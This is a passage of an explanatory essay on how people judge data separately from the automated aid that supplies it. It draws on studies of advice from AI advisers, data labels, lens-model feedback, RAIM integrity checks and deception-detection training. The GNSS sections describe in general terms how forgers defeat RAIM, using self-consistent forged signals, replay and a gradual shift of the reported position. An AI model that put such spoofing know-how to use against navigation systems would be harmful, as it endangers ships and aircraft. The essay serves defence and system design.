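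In the first study, with 196 participants, an argument for parole raised support by 5.1 points on average and an argument against it lowered support by 8.9. The AI's arguments moved opinions about as much as the human's, but people approved of the AI adviser less. In the parole case, they gave the AI 54.1 out of 100 and the human 62.0. In a case about an insanity plea, they gave the AI 49.1 and the human 59.0, and only this second difference was statistically significant.

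In the second study, 211 participants heard from both advisers, who took opposite sides. Again the two were about equally persuasive, and people approved of the AI less. They also trusted it less, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in competence and reliability | 3.47 | 3.14 |
| Trust in integrity and good intentions | 3.48 | 2.54 |

Participants who distrusted the AI changed their minds about as much as those who trusted it, and the correlations between trust in the adviser and change of mind were between −0.10 and 0.03. Aydin and Malle propose that people process the content of advice separately from evaluating its source.

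These participants accepted information from a source they had doubts about, which is almost the reverse of the officer who trusts her receiver but doubts the position it shows. Still, the result shows that people who give an AI adviser a low rating won't necessarily reject its advice. A company that measured only trust might wrongly conclude that its users were safe from bad advice.

The way a source presents itself can still affect belief in its content. Yazan and colleagues had a program rewrite the chatbot's answers in a warm style, with emojis and friendly phrases, for some participants. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the answers were written in this style (*p* = 0.030). The estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large but just missed significance (*p* = 0.057), so warmth may simply make people agree more, whether the answer is right or wrong. The effect across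 all answers was also not significant (*p* = 0.077).

The legal arguments may also have made it unusually easy to separate content from source. They were well made, a reader could weigh them for herself, and participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds. A bare fact, such as a ship's position or a refund deadline, comes with no reasoning to weigh, so she has to check it or rely on her opinion of the source.

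## What helps people judge the data separately from the machine?

On the *Royal Majesty*, the letters "DR" on a small screen in the chart room showed that the ship's position no longer came from satellites. The map the officers steered by had no such label. A note beside the ship's symbol reading "estimated, no satellite signal since 13:11" would have given them a reason to doubt the position, even if they still trusted the equipment.

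Designers can add labels of this kind, show users how an aid weighs its inputs, or build in automatic checks. Users can compare the data with another source and train to notice when something is wrong. Each remedy works against only some kinds of false data.

### Labelling the data

Meta-information is information about information, such as its source, age or reliability. Pfautz, Roth and colleagues (2006) apply the idea to the software that military commanders use in *The Role of Meta-Information in C2 Decision-Support Systems*. Two of them, Bisantz and Llinas, had worked on the Buffalo project.

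A display could give this information separately from the state of the equipment, or it could combine everything into one confidence figure. The following invented example shows what a ship's officer would see in four situations:

| | Receiver's self-test | Source and age of position | Comparison with radar | Single confidence figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is sound | Passed | Satellites, 1 second old | Agrees | 95% |
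| Signals are blocked | Passed | Estimate, last satellite fix 5 hours ago | Disagrees | 50% |
| Signals are forged | Passed | Satellites, 1 second old | Disagrees | 50% |
| Receiver is faulty | Failed | Satellites, 1 second old | Disagrees | 50% |

An officer who sees only "50%" can't tell which of the three problems she has, whereas the separate entries tell them apart.

The example also favours the single figure by assuming that the figure takes the radar into account. Many aids calculate their confidence from the same data as their output, so they may well show 95 per cent confidence if the forged signals are strong and agree with each other.

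The entries for source and age look correct when the signals are forged, because they record where the data seem to come from and when they arrived, and a forger imitates both. At Natanz, for example, a program that stamped each sensor reading on arrival would have marked the replayed readings as current.

Cryptographic authentication can make a source label harder to fake, since a forger can't produce a valid signature without the key. But Liu and Papadimitratos (2024) point out in *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* that an attacker can record genuine satellite signals and replay them somewhere else or later. The position would then be wrong even though the signals were correctly labeled "authenticated".

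We have little direct evidence on how well people use separate labels, or whether they do better with them than with one confidence figure. Researchers could test this by corrupting the data in some trials and breaking the equipment in others, then checking whether users with separate labels chose the right remedy more often than users with a single figure. In AI systems, the closest thing to a source label is a link to a web page, and people seldom open those links.

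Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of label in a simulated market for AI products. They varied how many of the systems were of low quality and how much sellers had to disclose, and compared people's choices with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. When buyers knew less than sellers about quality, fewer people adopted AI systems that would have helped them. Partial disclosure showed some potential to improve their decisions. This is encouraging for labels in general, but the disclosures concerned the quality of the systems, and knowing that a chatbot is good doesn't help a user when it has retrieved an outdated page.

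### Showing how an aid weighs its inputs

Suppose an aid scores aircraft from 0 (friendly) to 100 (hostile) on three cues: whether the aircraft answers an identification signal, how fast it flies and what route it takes. The aid weights these cues at 70, 20 and 10 per cent. A hostile aircraft that doesn't answer might score 100 on the first cue, 80 on speed and 60 on route, for a weighted total of 92.

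Suppose the enemy learns to forge the answer, so the first cue drops to 0 and the total to 22. An operator who sees only the total will take the aircraft for a friend. If she knows the weights and has heard about the forgeries, she can leave out the suspect cue. The other two cues give (0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 60) ÷ 0.3, or about 73, which points to an enemy. With weights of 10, 50 and 40 per cent, the forgery would have lowered the total only from 74 to 64, and she could have kept using the total.

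Feedback on an aid's judgement might help people judge the data separately from the machine. Seong and Bisantz (2008), in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust with decision aids*, tested such feedback in an aircraft identification task. They varied the quality of the aid and gave only some participants meta-information about it.

The feedback came from the lens model, which the Buffalo group had already used as a framework for trust. Seong and Bisantz used it to compare the person's judgement, the aid's judgement and the true state of the world. The match between the aid's judgement and the truth measures how good the aid is, the match between the person's judgement and the truth measures how well the person performs, and the match between the two judgements indicates how closely the person follows the aid.

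Suppose an aid's estimates correlate at only 0.4 with the truth. An operator whose judgements correlate at 0.9 with those estimates is following an inaccurate aid. If her judgements correlate at 0.7 with the truth, she is getting information from the cues that the aid's estimates don't capture.

Participants who received the meta-information performed significantly better than those who didn't, and they could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also matched the aid's quality more closely. This is some of the better evidence that explaining an aid can improve both judgement and trust, since many explanations only make people agree with the aid more.

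The lens model can also separate bad data from a bad program, at least on paper. If the errors that the cues can't explain are unrelated, a standard equation gives the correlation between an aid's estimates and the truth as

*r* = *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ × *G*.

Here *R*ₑ is how well the cues predict the truth, *R*ₛ is how consistently the aid uses the cues, and *G* is how closely the aid's weights match the best ones. Three aids can have the same accuracy for different reasons:

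| | *R*ₑ (data) | *R*ₛ (consistency) | *G* (weights) | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic program | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Badly chosen weights | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Corrupted data | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

If the corruption affects only one cue, the best weights change, so *G* also falls. A person who learns only that the aid's estimates correlate at 0.51 with the truth can judge the aid only as a whole, which is global trust. Feedback on the three terms would show her which part to doubt.

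Seong and Bisantz varied the quality of the aid and measured trust in the aid, so their results don't show whether people would use the feedback this way. Other research suggests that the feedback about the data matters most. *Cognitive feedback* is information about how cues, judgements and the truth relate to each other, and its task information component describes how the cues relate to the truth. In *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration* (1994), people needed task information to improve, while the display format made little difference. If so, showing an operator an aid's weights without explaining how much weight each cue deserves may achieve little.

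Task information doesn't always help, though. *On the effectiveness of cognitive feedback from an interface agent* describes ten experts who diagnosed problems in complex industrial machinery with help from a system that drew on past cases. Giving them task information changed neither their performance nor their mental effort. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and experts may already know how the cues in their field behave.

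*Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* used lens models to reanalyse an experiment on aircraft collisions. It found the same main effects as the original statistics, but revealed more about which information people had used and how the displays affected them. A similar analysis could show whether a new label leads people to give less weight to a suspect cue.

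*Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), a chapter on the same line of research as Seong and Bisantz's article, proposes giving people information about an aid's judgement in advance. This suits an aid whose behaviour doesn't change. But an enemy who corrupts the data can make the information out of date without changing the aid. If answers to identification signals predicted an aircraft's identity almost perfectly in training, an operator who learned this well will rely most on those answers. The operator will then be relying most on the cue that the enemy has started to forge.

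### Checking satellite signals against each other

Some checks need no human attention until they find a problem. A satellite receiver can test its own data because it usually picks up more signals than it needs, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Stanford's *Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)* describes the technique as particularly important in aviation and marine navigation.

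A receiver needs four signals because it has four unknowns, as Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* explains: three coordinates and the difference between its own clock and satellite time. For each satellite, the measured range is

range = distance from the satellite to the receiver + *b*,

where *b* is the clock error converted to metres. A clock that is wrong by one microsecond adds about 300 metres to every range. With four ranges, the receiver has four equations and can always find a position that fits, even if one range is wrong.

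A fifth signal makes the error visible. The receiver calculates a position, works out what each range should be from there and compares the results with its measurements. If one satellite's range is 500 metres too long, no position fits all five. But the receiver can't identify the faulty signal. Whichever one it leaves out, the remaining four will fit perfectly, because any four ranges do.

The receiver needs a sixth signal to identify the faulty one. It leaves out one signal at a time and tests whether the other five agree. Five of the six groups still include the faulty signal and don't agree. The sixth group agrees, so the receiver excludes the signal missing from that group and continues. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* gives the same minimums: four signals for a position, five to detect one faulty satellite and six to exclude it.

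Real ranges never fit exactly, so the receiver needs a limit on how large a mismatch to accept. A stricter limit catches smaller faults but causes more false alarms. A single system such as GPS typically offers about five to ten usable ranges, while all the systems together offer 25 to 35. Using more satellites makes the test stronger but also makes it more likely that at least one of them is faulty.

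RAIM works well when faults occur separately, because the range from a single broken satellite won't be consistent with the others. A forger can make all his signals consistent by picking a false position and clock error, calculating each range for that combination, and transmitting signals that produce those ranges. The receiver then finds a position that fits all of them, and the mismatch is close to zero whether there are six signals or thirty.

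Even a simple replay can go undetected. If an attacker receives genuine signals on a hill and rebroadcasts them to a ship, every signal reaches the ship late by the same amount. The ship's receiver treats this shared delay as an error in its own clock and reports the hill's position as the ship's.

A sudden jump in position might still reveal the forger, but *GNSS Spoofing Detection* describes how he can avoid one by first aligning his signals with the true ones and then slowly shifting the receiver's calculated position away from its real one. The receiver never loses its lock, and simple RAIM detects no fault because the errors are all consistent with the same false position. According to GPS World's *GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth*, work on new defences began in earnest after researchers demonstrated a forger's transmitter that simple RAIM couldn't detect. In a later field demonstration, a University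 of Texas team spoofed a small drone.

Zhang, Tuhin and Papadimitratos (2015) write in *Detection and Exclusion RAIM Algorithm against Spoofing/Replaying Attacks* that RAIM is widely used in safety-critical navigation but was designed without malicious faults in mind. It can even help a forger. Suppose a receiver picks up eight signals, five of them forged to agree on one false position. A program that keeps the largest group of consistent signals will discard the three true ones.

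The risk that remains after a passed test therefore depends on where the ship is. Suppose the test catches 99 per cent of single faults but no coordinated forgeries, and never gives a false alarm. In quiet waters, data are corrupt in 1 per cent of cases, and single faults cause nine-tenths of those. A pass lowers the risk of corrupt data to about 0.11 per cent. In a strait with many forgers, data are corrupt in 10 per cent of cases, and nine-tenths of those are forgeries. A pass there lowers the risk only to 9.1 per cent. An officer who sees a green light labelled "integrity" in both places could easily assume that the risk is the same.

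### Looking beyond the satellites

The obvious improvement is to check the satellite position against sources that a forger would have to attack separately. Liu and Papadimitratos use Wi-Fi, mobile phone masts and the device's own motion sensors. Earlier methods assumed that these sources could be trusted, but Liu and Papadimitratos assume that an attacker may also set up false Wi-Fi stations or phone masts, or replay signals from real ones.

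Their program calculates a position from every usable group of signals within each system. With eight satellites, there are 163 groups of four or more. If an attacker forges two of the eight, only 22 groups are free of forged signals, but those 22 still point to roughly the same place. The program uses the motion sensors to smooth out positions that the device couldn't have moved between. It then represents each position as a bell curve, wide if the position is uncertain and narrow if it is precise, and averages all the curves:

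*f*(*p*) = (*f*₁(*p*) + *f*₂(*p*) + … + *f*_L(*p*)) ÷ *L*.

The program raises an alarm if *f* is below a set limit at the position the receiver reports. Someone has to choose that limit. Liu and Papadimitratos set the highest acceptable rate of false alarms and then detect as many attacks as possible within it.

They tested the method on data from Kista, a technology district in Stockholm, and report that it detected attacks significantly better than the methods they compared it with. According to their analysis, it works only when enough groups of signals are genuine. An attacker who forges the satellite, Wi-Fi and phone-mast signals together can still succeed, but has to do much more work. They also assume that the attacker hasn't got into the device, because an intruder like the one at Natanz could falsify the motion sensors too.

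Motion sensors are a useful check on a vehicle's reported position because their data come from inside the vehicle. But their small errors build up over time, so any comparison has to allow for some drift. Someone faking the position can shift it slowly enough to stay within that allowance.

*Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes a way to detect forged satellite signals using a car's very small movements. A car bounces slightly over every bump in the road. Its motion sensors record the bounce, and under an open sky the real satellite signals show the same movement to within millimetres. A forger some distance away can't know when the car will hit the next bump, so in practice he can't reproduce the effect in his signals. Matching the movement of a particular car is much harder to fake than making the signals agree with each other.

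### How much a second source is worth

An officer can make the same kind of comparison by hand, for example by taking a radar bearing. She should learn more from the result if the two sources would rarely agree when the data were false.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that her data are corrupted. A second source agrees with them 95 per cent of the time when they are sound and 10 per cent of the time when they are corrupted. The second source might also share a feed with the first, in which case it agrees 95 per cent of the time either way. In 1,000 cases, she would see:

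| | Sound data | Corrupted data | Chance of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent source agrees | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Independent source disagrees | 45 | 90 | 66.7% |
| Source with shared feed agrees | 855 | 95 | 10% |
| Source with shared feed disagrees | 45 | 5 | 10% |

If an independent source agrees, the risk falls from 10 to 1.2 per cent. It stays at 10 per cent if the source that agrees shares the feed, although the two comparisons look the same to the officer and take equally long.

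She may also be wrong about whether her second source is independent. Suppose it usually is, but takes its data from the first source in one case out of five, perhaps because it switches over when its own signal is weak. It then agrees with corrupted data 27 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.95), and when the two sources agree, there is still a 3.1 per cent risk that the data are corrupted. The check is still useful, but the remaining risk is more than twice what she thinks.

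An attacker who knows about the check can also weaken it. If he makes the second source agree with his false data 70 per cent of the time, agreement lowers the risk only to 7.6 per cent.

If a third source independent of the other two also agreed, the risk would fall to about 0.1 per cent, but a third source that copies the second would not reduce it at all. Users can easily miss this with AI systems, since two chatbots that search the web may both repeat the same outdated page. A user should find out where each source gets its data before counting how many agree.

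Disagreement between the sources is harder to act on. It raises the chance that the data are corrupted to two in three, but the second source may be the one that is wrong. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* assumed his radar was wrong. According to Autrey's review of earlier research, in a US Air Force thesis on detecting false data, Moray, Hiskes, Lee and Muir found that operators doubted themselves when a system first proved unreliable, and blamed the system only after repeated errors.

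### Training people to find false data

Training seems the natural remedy when people fail to compare sources or draw the wrong conclusion from comparing them. Autrey (2001) tested it in *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection* with 32 graduate students at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The students played air defence commanders in a version of the simulation that Fields had used. They decided which aircraft to shoot down and reported any discrepancies in their information.

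The training drew on information manipulation theory, which describes how people deceive each other by violating the normal expectations of conversation. Autrey used two of these expectations: quality (information should be true) and quantity (there should be the right amount of it). For quality, participants learned to look for conflicts between what a radar reported directly and what arrived over the network about the same aircraft. For quantity, each aircraft should have produced one to three messages, so none or more than three could be a sign of deception.

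Everyone played for 20 minutes. Three groups then received a short lesson on quality, quantity or both, while a fourth group received none, and everyone played again. About half the aircraft in each session had a discrepancy. The table gives the average percentage of discrepancies that participants reported correctly:

| Lesson | Participants | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and quantity | 7 | 21.6% | 17.3% |
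| Quality only | 9 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Quantity only | 8 | 19.5% | 28.0% |
| None | 8 | 15.6% | 23.2% |

No trained group did significantly better than the untrained one in the second session, and no group changed significantly between sessions. The group that learned about quality did worse than the untrained group, with a *p*-value of 0.092 in one test and 0.010 in another that didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Autrey suggests that the lesson may have added to participants' mental workload.

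The first column suggests a simpler explanation, because the quality group was already the weakest before its lesson and its score then stayed the same. The lesson didn't make these people worse, though it may have kept them from improving with practice as the untrained group seemed to. The quantity lesson also looks less effective when compared with no lesson, since the group that received it gained 8.5 points and the untrained group gained 7.6.

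Autrey rightly calls the results inconclusive. Participants correctly answered only a little over half the questions about the lessons, which means many hadn't learned what they were supposed to apply. The instructions were to maximise their overall score, but Autrey was measuring the discrepancies they reported. Some stopped using the button for reporting discrepancies because it gave no response, and others were unsure what it was for. Because participants lost a point for every second that a hostile aircraft stayed in their airspace, many watched the score to see which aircraft were hostile instead of comparing messages. The computers also sometimes crashed during sessions.

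Participants reported fewer than one in five of the conflicts, even though they had heard that an enemy might manipulate the network. Unlike in Fields' second experiment, anyone who compared the messages on the screen could see the conflicts. The confusing button may explain some of the missed reports, but showing busy people two sources doesn't guarantee that they will compare them.

Earlier research gives training mixed support. In a 1998 study by Biros, which Autrey summarises, experience and suspicion about a specific situation helped users detect false information from a computer, but training didn't. Klein and Goodhue (1997) were more hopeful, finding that people can detect errors in data better when finding errors is an explicit goal and they have an incentive to do it. Autrey asked participants to report discrepancies but gave them no incentive to find any, since their chance of winning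 a pizza voucher didn't depend on what they found.

Autrey concludes that training should be specific to both the information system and the field of work. That seems right, because advice such as "look for inconsistencies" is hard to act on in a fast simulation. An instruction to compare the satellite position with a radar bearing every half hour is more useful to a ship's officer, if she also knows which of her instruments take their position from the satellites.

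### Time, workload and false suspicion

Checking takes time whether or not anything is wrong. Suppose an officer uses the independent source from the earlier example to make 10,000 comparisons at a minute each, or about 167 hours of work. If 10 per cent of the data are corrupted, she finds 900 of the 1,000 false positions, one for every 11 minutes of checking. She also gets 450 false alarms.

In quiet waters, where only 0.1 per cent of the data are corrupted, she finds nine false positions in the same 167 hours and gets about 500 false alarms, so more than 98 per cent of the disagreements are harmless. If each disagreement takes ten minutes to investigate, she spends another 85 hours on them. She may also learn to ignore disagreements, and keep ignoring them in the strait. Autrey describes the same danger with software that detects network intruders, which at very sensitive settings produces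 so many alarms that administrators may ignore a real one.

Making people more suspicious in general has similar drawbacks. McCornack and Levine found that moderate suspicion made people better at detecting lies, but other researchers found no benefit. Very suspicious people tended to treat everything as a lie. Biros found that suspicion made users of information systems less productive, and the warning in Daly's air battle led people to reject recommendations from an aid that nobody had tampered with.

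A warning that names the place, period and type of data avoids much of this effort, because an officer can then check satellite positions every few minutes in the strait and much less often in the open ocean.
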